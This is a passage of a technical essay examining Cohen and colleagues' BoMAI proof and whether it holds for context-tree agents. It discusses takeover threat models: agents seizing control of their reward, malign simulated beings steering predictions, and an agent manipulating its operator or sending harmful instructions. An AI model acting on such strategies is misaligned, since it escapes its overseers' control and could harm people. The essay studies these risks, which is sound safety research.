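The proof needs a definition of a harmless model, but a model outputs only numbers, so Cohen and colleagues use features to connect those numbers to the world. A real-world feature assigns a number between 0 and 1 to states of the world, and it must have a value at least once between any two consecutive actions. A model "models" a feature if, for every possible sequence of actions, the model's rewards have exactly the same probabilities as the feature's values. Maximising reward in the model is then the same as maximising the feature in the world.

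A model is benign if the feature it models does not depend on any outside event that the current episode's actions affect. The reward the operator enters is such a feature, but the content of the computer's memory a year later is not, because what the operator does outside could change it.

The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- **Prior Support.** The true environment $\mu$ and the mentor's true policy both have positive prior weight.
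- **Space Requirements.** For a small enough $\varepsilon$, every non-benign model that is $\varepsilon$-accurate needs more space than $\mu$.

A model is $\varepsilon$-accurate after some episode if, given BoMAI's policy, its probability for any future event differs from the true probability by at most $\varepsilon$. The definition covers the infinite future, so even a tiny error repeated in every episode would disqualify a model. It does not cover predictions about actions that BoMAI never takes.

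The definition of benign has a gap because it doesn't limit how contrived a feature can be. The computer in the room stores every action so far, and the air in the room supplies random noise. For any model, even the one that predicts the memory a year later, one could define a feature that combines the stored actions with the noise so that its probabilities match the model's rewards exactly. This feature depends only on what is in the room, so the model would count as benign. Every model would then be benign, and the theorem would offer no protection even though it is true.

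A natural repair is to allow only features with short descriptions. Cohen seems to have had this in mind in 2019, when a commenter on the forum post objected that features can be arbitrarily close to one another and Cohen answered that there are only finitely many short English sentences. The 2021 definition has no such restriction, and adding one causes the opposite problem. A model could predict correctly after every action BoMAI or the mentor takes, but wrongly predict a reward of 0 after some odd action that neither ever takes. This model probably matches no simple feature, so it would count as non-benign. Yet it might need less memory than $\mu$ because it skips part of the simulation, which would make the Space Requirements Assumption false. The theorem therefore needs a more careful definition of a feature than the paper gives.

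### The proof, step by step

Lemma and theorem numbers below follow the 2021 paper. Lemma 1 is a version of Bayes' rule for an agent that learns about its mentor only in the mentor's episodes.

1. **The prior has finite entropy (Lemma 3).** Entropy measures how much BoMAI has left to learn. There are many machines with $S$ states, but they share a total weight that falls quickly as $S$ grows, so the sum that defines the entropy is finite. Cohen and colleagues treat $N_S$ as exponential in $S$. Their 2019 paper gives a formula that grows slightly faster, but the sum still converges because the memory penalty also reduces the weight of machines with many states.

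2. **Exploration fades (Theorem 1).** In any episode, BoMAI expects to learn at least $p_{\text{exp}}\cdot\mathrm{IG}$, which is at least $p_{\text{exp}}^2/\eta$. It cannot expect to learn more in total than its initial entropy. Converting BoMAI's expectations into true ones costs a factor that depends on the prior weights of the truth, which gives
$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i p_{\text{exp},i}^2\ \le\ \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}<\infty,$$
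where $\pi^h$ is the mentor's policy. The exploration probability therefore goes to zero.

3. **The truth keeps some weight (Lemma 2).** Consider 1 divided by the posterior weight of the true environment and mentor. Under the true probabilities, the expected value of this quantity never increases. A positive quantity with this property converges to a finite value with probability 1, so the weight of the truth cannot sink to zero.

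4. **Predictions about the mentor become accurate (Theorem 2).** Suppose the MAP model's probability for some course of a mentor-led episode is wrong by at least $\varepsilon$. BoMAI would then expect such an episode to shift its beliefs, because the truth still has weight, and it would keep exploring with at least a certain probability. By step 2 the exploration probability goes to zero, so errors of this size must stop.

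5. **Predictions about BoMAI's own policy become accurate (Theorem 3).** Hutter proved in 2009 that the predictions of a MAP model converge to the truth on the sequence that actually occurs, if the truth has positive prior weight. As exploration fades, that sequence consists almost entirely of BoMAI's own behaviour.

6. **BoMAI reaches the mentor's level (Theorem 4).** BoMAI's plan is the best one according to the MAP model, so the model rates it at least as highly as the mentor's policy. By steps 4 and 5, both ratings become accurate. BoMAI's true expected reward per episode therefore falls short of the mentor's by no more than an amount that shrinks to zero.

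7. **Models that need too much memory drop out (Lemma 4).** Combine all models that need more space than $\mu$ into a single hypothesis $\rho$. The probability that the data favour $\rho$ over $\mu$ by a factor of $c$ or more infinitely often is at most $1/c$. A small enough $\beta$ gives $\mu$ a head start larger than $c$. With $c=1{,}000$, there is at most a 0.1 per cent chance that BoMAI keeps returning to such models forever.

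8. **BoMAI's model is eventually benign (Theorem 5).** Suppose that late in BoMAI's life its MAP model is not benign. Hutter's theorem implies that the model is $\varepsilon$-accurate, so by the Space Requirements Assumption it needs more space than $\mu$. But step 7 has excluded such models, except with a probability that goes to zero as $\beta$ does.

The safety result needs only Hutter's theorem, steps 7 and 8, and the two assumptions. Steps 1 to 6 show that the agent is also useful. The combination makes the result interesting, because an agent that always returned a blank text would be unambitious too, without being useful.

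Some of the guarantees are weaker than they sound. Step 2 does not mean that the mentor can eventually retire. An exploration probability of $1/i$ in episode $i$ would satisfy the theorem, and the mentor would then lead about 14 of the first million episodes but could expect further calls forever. In step 4, the proof shows that the exploration probability is at least

$$\min\left\{1,\ \tfrac12\,\eta\,z^3\,\varepsilon\left(1-\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\right)^2\right\},$$

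where $z$ is the lowest weight that the truth ever has. For $z=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ this is about $1.3\times10^{-10}\,\eta$. BoMAI could therefore make errors of 10 per cent for a very long time while almost never calling the mentor, and it has no way of knowing $z$.

The theorem also doesn't specify what value of $\beta$ a designer should use. Suppose that, before the memory penalty, the true model has a weight of $2^{-1000}$ and a non-benign rival has $2^{-200}$ but needs 10 more cells. The true model starts with more weight than the rival only if $\beta$ is below $2^{-80}$, or about $8\times10^{-25}$. At that value, a model needs 80 more bits of evidence for every extra cell it uses. If the true model needs a million more cells than some crude alternative, it has to predict the data 80 million bits better to overcome the memory penalty alone. Until then BoMAI plans with cruder models,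 and the Space Requirements Assumption covers only accurate ones. A smaller $\beta$ also typically reduces $w(\mu)$, which raises the limit on exploration in step 2.

### The evidence for the space assumption

Cohen and colleagues summarise the Space Requirements Assumption as the claim that modelling the room and the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room alone. They tested a simpler claim, that larger environments need models with more memory. Their data were results that programmers had posted for OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test problems. For each of ten environments, they selected the agent with the smallest network from the neural-network agents that scored above the median. They measured the size of an environment by the number of variables describing its state, and memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer.

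Network width generally increased with the size of the environment. The smallest environment, with 2 variables, had a network of width 20, and the widest network, at 1,600, was for an environment with 24 variables. But an environment with 3 variables needed a width of only 8, and another with 24 needed only 400.

This is weak evidence for the assumption. The networks had to choose good actions, which does not require a model of the environment. Their designers also had no particular reason to make them as small as possible, so the widths partly reflect habit. Most importantly, the ten environments are separate problems, while the assumption compares a room with the same room plus its surroundings. Cohen and colleagues do not claim to settle the matter, and say the next step would be to compare environments where one fully contains the other.

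Another commenter on the forum post pointed out that predicting the operator may require predicting what the operator expects to happen after leaving the room, so a simulation of the outside world could help with predictions inside it. Cohen replied that such a simulation would not be perfectly useful, so a model without it would still need fewer computational resources. The commenter was discussing computation time, but the point applies equally to memory. If much of the simulation is also useful for predicting the operator, the dangerous model may need only slightly more memory than the benign one, and $\beta$ would have to be extremely small to separate them.

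### Simulated aliens

Cohen offered prizes for comments on the 2019 post, and the largest, $120, went to Wei Dai for an objection about simulated aliens. Dai and Christiano argued that the MAP model might be a malign simulator hypothesis. Much of the discussion concerned the penalty on computation steps, which Cohen and colleagues had replaced with the memory penalty by their 2020 conference paper.

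Christiano's most technical objection no longer applies. The first prior penalised a model for the steps it ran in each episode, but not for the work of writing the model down. A program could therefore compute its predictions for a huge number of episodes in advance, store them in a table and avoid almost all of the penalty. Cohen conceded the point and put the chance that simulated beings would dominate that prior at about one in five. The current prior has no time penalty, and a stored table helps during an episode only if it fits on the limited tape.

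Dai also worried about quantum physics. An ordinary computer seems to need exponential time to simulate a quantum system exactly, so a time penalty would heavily penalize the true model and leave the aliens, with their clever approximations, in control for a long time. The change of prior largely removes this concern because, by a standard result in complexity theory, an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one with only moderately more memory if it is allowed exponentially more time.

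The central objection still stands under the memory penalty, which undercuts one of Cohen's replies to it. Cohen had argued that the aliens' prediction method would run faster without the aliens, so a time penalty would favour the method alone. Dai answered that the method alone might take much longer to describe. For example, the shortest program that gets a stranded robot to another star may be a general intelligence that works out the details itself. The memory penalty does not penalise the aliens for being slow. Every model starts in the phase between episodes, so a civilisation could evolve on the unlimited tape before BoMAI takes its first action and do all its research and planning there. During an episode it would need only enough cells for its predictions and its instructions.

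Cohen could adapt the reply by arguing that the instructions take up extra cells, and that each cell multiplies a model's weight by $\beta$. This works if the aliens' predictions need as much memory as the plain method's. The outcome then depends on how many bits the aliens save in description length, how many cells they add and how small $\beta$ is. Nobody has estimated the first two.

Another of Cohen's replies still applies. BoMAI plans with only its highest-weighted model, so simulated beings gain nothing from having 2 or 10 per cent of the total weight, and different groups cannot combine their shares as they could in a mixture such as AIXI's. Christiano doubted that using a single model helps much, because for most possible laws of physics the best model might itself contain such beings.

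Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, described a model that could manipulate BoMAI without making a false prediction that anyone would notice. The model predicts correctly for every action the mentor might take and for one additional action that it selects, and it predicts a reward of 0 for everything else. BoMAI then takes the selected action, as long as its predicted reward is at least as high as that of the mentor's best action. Cohen replied that the assumptions rule out the model if it selects the action according to effects on the outside world, and that the model is harmless otherwise. Shah accepted this. The reply is less secure under the current prior, because the simulated beings could work out the outside effects between episodes and carry only their conclusion into the episode.

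### Before the limit

Christiano also pointed out that the theorem allows aliens to cause trouble any finite number of times. Their model loses weight each time it mispredicts, so the trouble eventually stops, but a single success could be a disaster. He thought the asymptotic result did not need the 2019 design's amnesia device, a drug the operator sometimes had to take before leaving to erase recent memories, because once the MAP model stops making false predictions, BoMAI can no longer act on a false belief that its own actions would expose. Cohen answered that the aim was an algorithm and a setup that become benign without dangerous behaviour along the way. Christiano thought this aim understandable but stronger than what the theorem establishes.

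The objection about what BoMAI might do before it becomes benign also applies to the current version. Dai asked for a bound on how long this period could last, and neither the 2019 nor the 2021 paper gives one. The proof also assumes that the computer keeps running as intended, which a successful early attack could prevent.

Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument about this period. They expect BoMAI to learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, since the mentor's episodes can demonstrate this repeatedly. BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, so it would take much longer to learn enough to make elaborate plans there. This argument is plausible for models that BoMAI builds gradually from experience, but less reassuring for a simulator hypothesis, which could predict everything about the door correctly and already contain beings with detailed plans.

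In the 2019 discussion, Cohen added that a small enough $\beta$ would make BoMAI useless rather than dangerous if the reasoning failed. Dai replied that a designer would have to raise $\beta$ until the agent became useful, without knowing where the dangerous range begins, and that trial and error would be unsafe. Cohen proposed starting with a safe $\beta$ and gradually excluding the models that used the least computation, but acknowledged that this needed more thought. Replacing the time penalty with a memory penalty does not solve the problem, because the theorem still gives no safe value of $\beta$.

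Even in the limit, the guarantee covers BoMAI's incentives, not all of its effects. Dai noted that BoMAI might manipulate the operator into giving it full reward, and that the operator might then carry a persuasive and harmful idea out of the room. Cohen replied that BoMAI would not choose its words for their effects outside the room, so any catastrophe would be accidental. Dai also objected to calling such an agent "benign", and the revised title used "unambitious" instead. The 2021 paper adds that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which are correct only to the extent that the operator can tell right answers from wrong ones. It suggests putting two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, so that each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

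## Which steps of the BoMAI proof hold for context trees

The BoMAI proof requires only a countable model class, a prior with finite entropy that gives the true environment positive weight, and a measure of model size that the prior can penalise. Context trees are simple enough that one can check each requirement by direct calculation. Cohen and colleagues do not discuss context trees, and Veness and colleagues wrote before BoMAI existed, so anyone combining the two has to derive the consequences from the definitions.

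MC-AIXI-CTW has no mentor, episodes or sealed room, so the BoMAI theorem does not apply to it directly. A fair test keeps these parts of BoMAI and replaces only the Turing machines, using one set of context trees to predict the percepts and another to predict the bits of the mentor's actions. Which steps of the proof hold then depends on whether the leaves keep learning, as in the published agent, or have fixed values from a countable grid. It also depends on whether the class contains the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

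### Leaves that keep learning

BoMAI's Prior Support Assumption fails for the published class of context trees under either of two definitions of a hypothesis. *Context-tree weighting and Bayesian Context Trees* (2022) treats the tree as the model and the probabilities at its leaves as parameters, so a hypothesis can be either a tree shape with KT estimators at its leaves or a shape together with exact leaf values. Under the first definition, the class is finite, but Veness and colleagues point out that it contains no stationary $n$-Markov environment. Under the second, the class does contain such environments, but the continuous prior gives each one a weight of zero.

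The hybrid is not yet defined, so suppose that it plans with the highest-weighted shape, uses the KT estimates at the leaves, and counts information about both the shape and the leaf values when deciding whether to call the mentor. Suppose also that trees with fixed leaf values describe the environment and the mentor exactly.

**Entropy of the shapes.** The tree prior tosses a fair coin at every node above the maximum depth, and each toss adds one bit of entropy. The total entropy is therefore the expected number of tosses. A node has two children with probability 1/2 and none otherwise, which makes one child on average. The expected number of nodes is therefore one at every depth, and since there are $D$ levels above the maximum depth,

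$$\mathrm{Ent}(\text{shape})=D\ \text{bits}.$$

For $D=2$, the single-leaf tree has weight 1/2 and a one-bit code, and the other four trees each have weight 1/8 and a three-bit code. The expected code length, which equals the entropy, is 1/2 + 4 × 3/8 = 2 bits. For $D=96$ the entropy is only 96 bits, despite the huge number of possible trees, because small trees have most of the weight. The nine trees in the cheese maze have maximum depths from 96 to 104, so their combined entropy is 900 bits.

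This result depends on the depth limit. Without one, the coin tossing still ends with probability one, but the expected number of tosses and the entropy are both infinite. Both become finite if the coin favours stopping, so that each node splits with probability $\lambda<\tfrac12$. The entropy with unlimited depth is then $h(\lambda)/(1-2\lambda)$, where $h(\lambda)$ is the entropy of one toss. For $\lambda=0.4$ this is about 4.9 bits. *Posterior Representations for Bayesian Context Trees* (2022) describes a tree prior with an adjustable penalty of this kind. *Context Tree Prior Distributions based on Node Weighting with exact Bayes Factors* (2026) shows that this prior, the context tree weighting prior, and priors based on branching processes are special cases of one representation.

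**Information in the leaves.** The leaf values are a different matter, because an exact real number contains unlimited information. Under the KT prior, the first observation at a leaf reveals about 0.44 bits about the leaf's probability $\theta$. For large $n$, the total from $n$ observations is about

$$\tfrac12\log_2 n-0.4\ \text{bits}.$$

This comes to 4.6 bits after 1,000 observations and 9.6 bits after a million, and it grows without limit. Step 1 of the proof therefore holds for the tree shapes but not for complete hypotheses.

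The exploration bound in step 2 divides the information left to learn by the prior weight of the true environment. With KT leaves, the information is infinite and the weight is zero, so the bound is useless.

The conclusion itself fails too. Suppose that the environment is already known and that the mentor makes one yes-or-no choice per episode, saying yes with a fixed but unknown probability. After the mentor has led $n$ episodes, one more is worth about $0.72/n$ bits. With $\eta=0.5$, the exploration probability is then about $0.36/n$. The number of mentor episodes grows like $\sqrt{0.72\,i}$, where $i$ counts all episodes, and the exploration probability falls like

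$$p_{\text{exp},i}\approx\frac{0.42}{\sqrt i}.$$

The mentor leads about 850 of the first million episodes. The probability that the mentor leads an episode goes to zero, but the sum of its squares over the first $i$ episodes is roughly $0.18\ln i$, which grows without bound. Cohen and colleagues remark that their theorem essentially makes exploration shrink faster than $1/\sqrt i$, a guarantee the KT version narrowly fails to meet.

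Step 3 fails because the exact truth has zero weight from the start. The probability that the truth assigns to the data also keeps growing relative to the probability that the learner assigns. After a million tosses of a fair coin that happen to split evenly, the exact hypothesis "fair coin" has assigned the data about 1,250 times the probability that the KT estimator has.

A weaker version of the step does hold. Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, notes that averaging over the parameters of each family can reduce a continuous class to a countable one. KT leaves do this averaging for each tree shape. The argument of step 3 then applies to the correct shape, whose weight stays above some positive number for all leaf values except a set with prior probability zero.

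### Predicting an episode and predicting forever

The BoMAI proof uses the convergence theorem for MAP models from Hutter's paper on minimum description length. This principle selects the hypothesis with the shortest combined code for itself and the data, which is the MAP model if code lengths match prior weights. The theorem covers any countable class that contains the truth, and the convergence is in total variation. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two hypotheses assign to the same event, including events over the entire infinite future.

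KT leaves cannot meet this standard even for a coin of fixed bias $\theta_0$. Let $A$ be the event that the long-run frequency of ones equals $\theta_0$. By the law of large numbers, $A$ has true probability 1. The KT estimator's forecast of the future is an average over all values of $\theta$, weighted by a continuous posterior density. For each value, the long-run frequency is $\theta$, so the forecast gives $A$ the posterior probability that $\theta$ is exactly $\theta_0$, which is zero. After any finite amount of data,

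$$d\ \ge\ \left|\,1-0\,\right|=1,$$

and 1 is the largest value that the distance can have.

*Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) uses limiting frequencies in the same way to prove that no predictor can succeed in total variation for every coin bias. There are uncountably many biases, and no predictor can give positive probability to each of their limiting frequencies. The same argument applies to context trees, because some context must occur infinitely often, and every tree gives probability zero to the event that the frequency in that context converges to any given value.

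Certainty about a pattern does not help. Hutter mentions the black raven paradox, which concerns how likely it is that all ravens are black after many observations of black ravens. Suppose an environment always returns 0, and the agent has seen $n$ zeros. The KT probability that the next $h$ bits are also 0 is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{h-1}\frac{n+j+\frac12}{n+j+1}\ \approx\ \sqrt{\frac{n}{n+h}}.$$

After 1,000 zeros, the probability that the next 100 bits are all zeros is about 95 per cent. It falls to about 50 per cent for the next 3,000 bits and 10 per cent for the next 99,000. The probability that the zeros continue forever is 0, however many the agent has seen.

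A forecast over one episode is much easier. For a coin with a bias strictly between 0 and 1, the expected total variation distance over the next $m$ tosses is at most about $\tfrac12\sqrt{m/n}$ after $n$ observations. With 100 tosses per episode, this bound is 5 per cent after 10,000 observations and 0.5 per cent after a million. *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (2009) explains that total variation corresponds to a horizon that grows without limit, whereas a standard based on the average error of the next prediction can be met even for the class of all stationary processes.

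Steps 4 to 6 concern only one episode at a time, so their conclusions still hold for KT leaves, though the proof is different. The agent always has something left to learn about the mentor's probabilities, so its exploration probability cannot fall to zero while the number of mentor episodes stays the same, and it eventually calls the mentor again. Every context that keeps recurring under the mentor or the agent therefore provides unlimited data, and the observed frequencies approach the true ones. A tree shape that merges two recurring contexts with different probabilities loses evidence in proportion to the number of visits to the rarer one, so the agent eventually stops using it. The agent's forecasts for its own episodes and the mentor's become accurate, and its expected reward reaches the mentor's level.

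Step 7, which excludes heavy models, also has a KT version. It compares the correct shape with all larger shapes combined. If the leaf values are drawn from the KT prior, the probability that the larger shapes overtake the correct one infinitely often shrinks to zero as the prior's penalty on size increases.

Step 8 fails outright because it uses the version of accuracy that covers the whole future, and no tree with KT leaves is ever $\varepsilon$-accurate in that sense for any $\varepsilon$ below 1. The proof needs the MAP model to become accurate with probability 1, but for KT leaves that probability is 0. The Space Requirements Assumption still holds trivially, since there are no accurate models for it to restrict.

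One could redefine accuracy to cover only the next episode. For Turing machines, this would make the Space Requirements Assumption much harder to believe, because the assumption would have to cover models that predict the next episode well but are set to deviate later. A context tree cannot be set to deviate at a later time, so the change would have less of a drawback here. The definition of "benign" would still have a further problem.

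### Leaves with fixed values

With discretised context trees, each hypothesis is a tree shape with a fixed probability at every leaf, chosen from the grid that Veness and colleagues suggested. The grid can be finite or contain every rational number, as long as its prior has finite entropy. If the environment's probabilities lie on the grid and its tree is no deeper than $D$, the true environment has positive prior weight.

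The entropy is again easy to calculate. Each split adds one leaf, and half of the $D$ expected tosses lead to a split, so a tree has $1+D/2$ leaves on average. If the prior over grid values has entropy $g$, then

$$\mathrm{Ent}(w)=D+\left(1+\frac D2\right)g\ \text{bits}.$$

With 1,024 equally likely values, $g=10$. A single tree with $D=96$ then has an entropy of 586 bits, and the nine trees of the cheese maze together have 5,490 bits.

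Steps 1 to 6 hold as Cohen and colleagues wrote them if the entropy is finite, the weights are positive, and the mentor's policy also belongs to its discretised class. None of those steps depends on what a Turing machine can do. Hutter's theorem does not assume that the environment is stationary or allows recovery from mistakes. Hutter calls countability its "severest restriction", and the grid satisfies this restriction by making the class countable.

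The guarantees remain very weak in practice. Take an environment with one percept bit and a three-leaf tree, whose shape costs 5 bits and whose leaf values cost 30, so that its weight is $2^{-35}$. If the mentor's policy is equally simple, the bound in step 2 is

$$\frac{\eta\times1{,}172}{2^{-35}\times2^{-35}}\approx1.4\times10^{24}\,\eta.$$

No exploration probability exceeds one, so with $\eta=0.5$ the bound does not restrict the first $7\times10^{23}$ episodes at all.

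Using only the MAP model also weakens the error bounds. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, prove that its total squared error is at most $21/w(\mu)$, compared with $\ln(1/w(\mu))$ for the full mixture. For the three-leaf environment these bounds are about $7\times10^{11}$ and 24. They also show that the MAP model's total error can actually be exponentially larger for some classes, even classes of simple coins. In their coin example, though, the error falls like $1/n$ for a very long time, which they consider tolerable.

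Step 7 needs a penalty that the designer can adjust to make all models larger than the truth as unlikely as desired. The standard tree prior doesn't allow this because its splitting probability is fixed at 1/2. Replacing 1/2 with an adjustable probability $\lambda$ and lowering it provides the penalty. A tree with $L$ leaves has $L-1$ splits, so its weight contains the factor $\lambda^{L-1}$, which penalizes tree size as BoMAI's $\beta^{\text{Space}}$ penalizes memory.

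For the three-leaf environment, the five shapes with three splits account for most of the weight of larger trees when $\lambda$ is small. The true tree's advantage over all of them together is

$$\frac{w(\mu)}{w(\text{larger trees})}\approx\frac{\lambda^2\,2^{-30}}{5\lambda^3}=\frac{2^{-30}}{5\lambda}.$$

Setting $\lambda$ to about $1.9\times10^{-13}$ makes the advantage 1,000. By Hutter's lemma, the probability that larger trees keep returning as the MAP model is then at most 0.1 per cent.

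The argument proves more than Cohen and colleagues state. The likelihood ratio between the larger trees and the truth is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a non-negative martingale starting at 1 ever reaches $c$ is at most $1/c$. So with probability at least 99.9 per cent, the larger trees never become the MAP model, even early on. An agent that plans with the whole mixture gets a similar guarantee. If the truth starts with a million times the combined weight of the larger trees, their combined weight never exceeds a thousandth of the truth's, with the same probability.

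**Confidence without data.** These results have a drawback at leaves the agent has never visited. Suppose actions and percepts have one bit each, the agent has always chosen action 0, and each percept has repeated the one before. The tree branches first on the most recent bit, which is the action, so it can use the previous percept only after splitting on the action. The tree that captures the pattern therefore has a leaf for action 1 with no data.

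A KT estimator predicts 1/2 at that leaf. In the discretised class, every grid value there fits the data equally well, so the MAP model uses whichever value the prior favours. On a uniform grid all 1,024 values tie, and BoMAI breaks ties arbitrarily, so the prediction might be 0.999 or 0.001. A prior that favours simple fractions might make it exactly 0 or 1. Suppose the percept is a reward. If the prediction is too high, the agent tries action 1 and discovers the mistake. If it is too low, the agent avoids the action, and only the mentor can supply the evidence to correct it.

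Poland and Hutter describe a similar overconfidence at a leaf that does have data. Their class contains a fair coin and a coin that always shows 0, with equal prior weights. If the fair coin shows 0 on its first toss, the MAP model gives probability 1 to another 0 on the next. Hutter also warns that although estimates of a fixed policy's value converge, choosing the policy with the highest estimate is often a bad idea because it leads to too little exploration.

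The overconfidence comes from relying on a single hypothesis. An agent that averages over a symmetric grid predicts 1/2 at an empty leaf, just as MC-AIXI-CTW does. Since the Ville bound also covers mixtures, a designer could keep this cautious prediction and still limit the influence of large trees. But steps 4, 5 and 8 would have to be restated, because Cohen and colleagues formulate them for the MAP model.

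### When no tree is right

A context tree of depth 96 is unlikely to model a sealed room with people in it exactly. Hutter observes that an environment containing a learning agent is non-stationary while that agent learns. The operator and the mentor both learn from one episode to the next. BoMAI with context trees will therefore usually be misspecified, which undermines every step of the proof that refers to the true environment.

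Step 1 still holds for discretised trees, because entropy depends only on the prior. Step 2 can fail, even in a small example. Suppose the grid has only the values 0.4 and 0.6, with equal weights, and the real coin is fair. Each toss multiplies or divides the ratio of the two weights by 1.5, with equal probability. The ratio therefore follows a random walk that returns to its starting point infinitely often, about 800 times on average in the first million tosses. At each return the agent is as uncertain as it was at the beginning, and the next toss is expected to yield 0.029 bits of information. With $\eta=0.5$ and one toss per episode, the exploration probability returns to about 1.5 per cent each time, so the sum of its squares is infinite.

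Steps 3 to 5 fail in the same example. The true coin has no weight, and the weight of each available coin repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero. The MAP model keeps switching between 0.4 and 0.6 forever and is always wrong by 0.1. A finer grid reduces this error. If neighbouring values are 0.001 apart, the closest one is wrong by at most 0.0005, which changes the probability of any event in 100 tosses by at most 5 percentage points. The distance over the whole future is still 1, because the true coin and the model have different limiting frequencies.

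Step 6 fails when the context window is too short, however fine the grid is. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for naming the random bit from 100 cycles earlier, which lies outside a 96-bit context. A mentor who keeps notes earns 1 every time, but a plan based on these trees can only guess, so it earns 1/2 on average and the hybrid never reaches the mentor's level.

The failure of step 7 matters most for safety. If the model class contains the true environment, no larger tree can keep gaining evidence against it, because nothing predicts better than the truth. A fixed prior penalty on larger trees is then enough to favor the true one. Without the true environment in the class, the best small tree is only an approximation, and a larger tree may predict slightly better at every step. Its advantage then grows in proportion to the data and eventually outweighs the fixed penalty.

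Suppose an extra split improves predictions by 0.001 bits per observation. With $\lambda=1.9\times10^{-13}$, the penalty is about 42 bits for the split plus 10 bits for the value at the additional leaf, so the larger tree overtakes the smaller one after about 52,000 observations. Squaring $\lambda$, to about $3.5\times10^{-26}$, delays this only to about 95,000. The larger tree would also eventually overtake the smaller one if the penalty grew like $\log n$. Only a penalty proportional to the number of observations could prevent this forever, and it would also exclude any genuine improvement of the same size.

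Hutter disputes the common claim that methods like MAP selection do not need the truth in the class. They can be used without it, but they give good results only if some member of the class is at least close to the truth. Poland and Hutter also say that both MAP and mixture predictions generally need the truth to be in the class. The depth limit is the only restriction on size that no amount of evidence can overcome, because the class contains no tree of depth 97.

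### Harmless but not benign

Even if the model class contains the true environment, the last step of the proof depends on the definition of "benign", which requires a model's rewards to match a suitable real-world feature exactly. Cohen and colleagues note that a model may fail this test because its rewards match a feature that depends on the outside world, or because they match no recognisable feature.

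A weak model usually fails in the second way. For example, a tree with a single leaf might predict a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, whatever the agent does. If the operator's real rewards depend on the agent's messages, no natural feature of the room behaves like this, so the tree is non-benign. But an agent that plans with this tree rates all actions equally, so it has no reason to influence anything.

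KT leaves fail even when the tree has the right shape. The definition compares forecasts made before any data arrive, and at that point a KT tree gives each future reward bit a probability of exactly 1/2. If the operator's rewards have different probabilities, the forecasts don't match exactly. Under a natural reading of "feature", the published class may therefore contain no benign model, and an agent that uses it would contradict the theorem's conclusion in every episode without doing any harm.

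In the discretised class, the true tree is benign, since its rewards match the ones the operator enters. But false predictions about untried actions are a problem here too. Changing the true tree's value at a leaf that neither the agent nor the mentor ever reaches gives a non-benign tree of the same size that is just as accurate in practice. If the neighbouring branch is also a leaf, merging the two gives a tree smaller than the true tree. With a small enough $\lambda$, this smaller tree has more prior weight than the true one, and experience never provides evidence against it.

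These trees violate the Space Requirements Assumption when it is stated in terms of tree size instead of memory. Step 7 holds and excludes every larger tree, but the MAP model can remain non-benign forever.

The gap in BoMAI's definition might let this step hold for context trees. A contrived feature, built from the stored actions and the noise in the room, can match any context tree, just as it can match any Turing machine. Every tree then counts as benign, including the single leaf and the tree with the false prediction.

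The label "benign" would also cover a tree that leads to harm. Suppose an unvisited leaf predicts a reward of 1 if the agent tells the operator to do something dangerous after leaving the room. The contrived feature makes this tree benign, but the agent will send the message if the predicted reward is high enough. The agent would be acting on a mistaken reward prediction, not trying to affect the outside world, but the instruction could still harm people.

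Restricting features to those with short descriptions helps less here than it might for Turing machines. The contrived feature's description consists of a fixed part, for the computer and the noise, plus the tree, which may take only 35 bits. A length limit high enough to allow "the reward that the operator enters" has to cover a person, a reward and a means of entering it, so it would probably also allow the contrived features of small trees. Whether a tree counted as benign would then depend mostly on its size.

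BoMAI's definition of "benign" also depends on the sealed room. MC-AIXI-CTW was designed to run without one, and outside the room an action may earn its reward through its effects on the world. For example, an agent that controls a heating system might receive rewards from the people in the building. An accurate tree would then predict rewards that depend on how the agent's actions affect those people, so even a correct model would be non-benign by BoMAI's standard.

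A definition suited to weak agents would require that no hypothesis can compute what the current action will cause in the outside world. Context trees satisfy this at the depths used in the experiments, whether or not the model class contains the true environment. This follows from how little a tree can compute, so proving it requires neither a size penalty nor a limit theorem. But the property does not establish whether the agent's predictions are correct or its actions useful, both of which the BoMAI proof was meant to address.

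### The steps compared

The table assumes the hybrid agent with BoMAI's room, episodes and mentor. In the first two columns, context trees with fixed leaf values describe the environment and the mentor exactly. In the last column, the trees are discretised and do not describe them exactly.

| Step | Requirement | KT leaves | Discretised, truth in the class | Misspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finite entropy | A prior with finite total uncertainty | Fails: $D$ bits per shape, but unlimited information in the leaves | Holds | Holds |
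| 2. Exploration fades | Finite entropy and positive weight for the truth | Bound fails: exploration fades, but its squares can add up to infinity | Holds, with an enormous bound | Can fail: exploration may keep returning |
| 3. The truth keeps weight | Positive prior weight for the truth | Fails for the exact truth, holds for the correct shape with almost all leaf values | Holds | Fails: the truth has no weight |
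| 4. Accurate predictions about the mentor | Steps 2 and 3 | Holds for one episode, by a different proof | Holds | Fails in general |
| 5. Accurate predictions about the agent's own policy | Countable class containing the truth | Holds for one episode, fails for the whole future | Holds, even for the whole future | Fails in general |
| 6. Mentor-level reward | Steps 4 and 5 | Holds, by the one-episode versions | Holds | Fails in general |
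| 7. Heavy models drop out | A size penalty and positive weight for the truth | Holds on average over leaf values, relative to the correct shape | Holds, with tree size in place of memory | Fails: growing evidence overtakes a fixed penalty |
| 8. The MAP model becomes benign | Whole-future accuracy, step 7 and the Space Requirements Assumption | Fails: no tree is ever accurate enough | Not guaranteed: equal or smaller trees can be non-benign, unless contrived features count | Fails, unless contrived features count |

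## What can go wrong without any simulator

An agent could act against the people who built it even if none of its hypotheses contained a scheming simulated being. Cohen and colleagues designed BoMAI mainly to prevent one such case, in which the agent maximises its reward by taking control of how people provide it. For this to happen, the agent's model only has to predict that some unintended action leads to more reward, and its planner has to look far enough ahead to count the increase. A context tree can make that prediction without representing why the action works.

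### A false fault report

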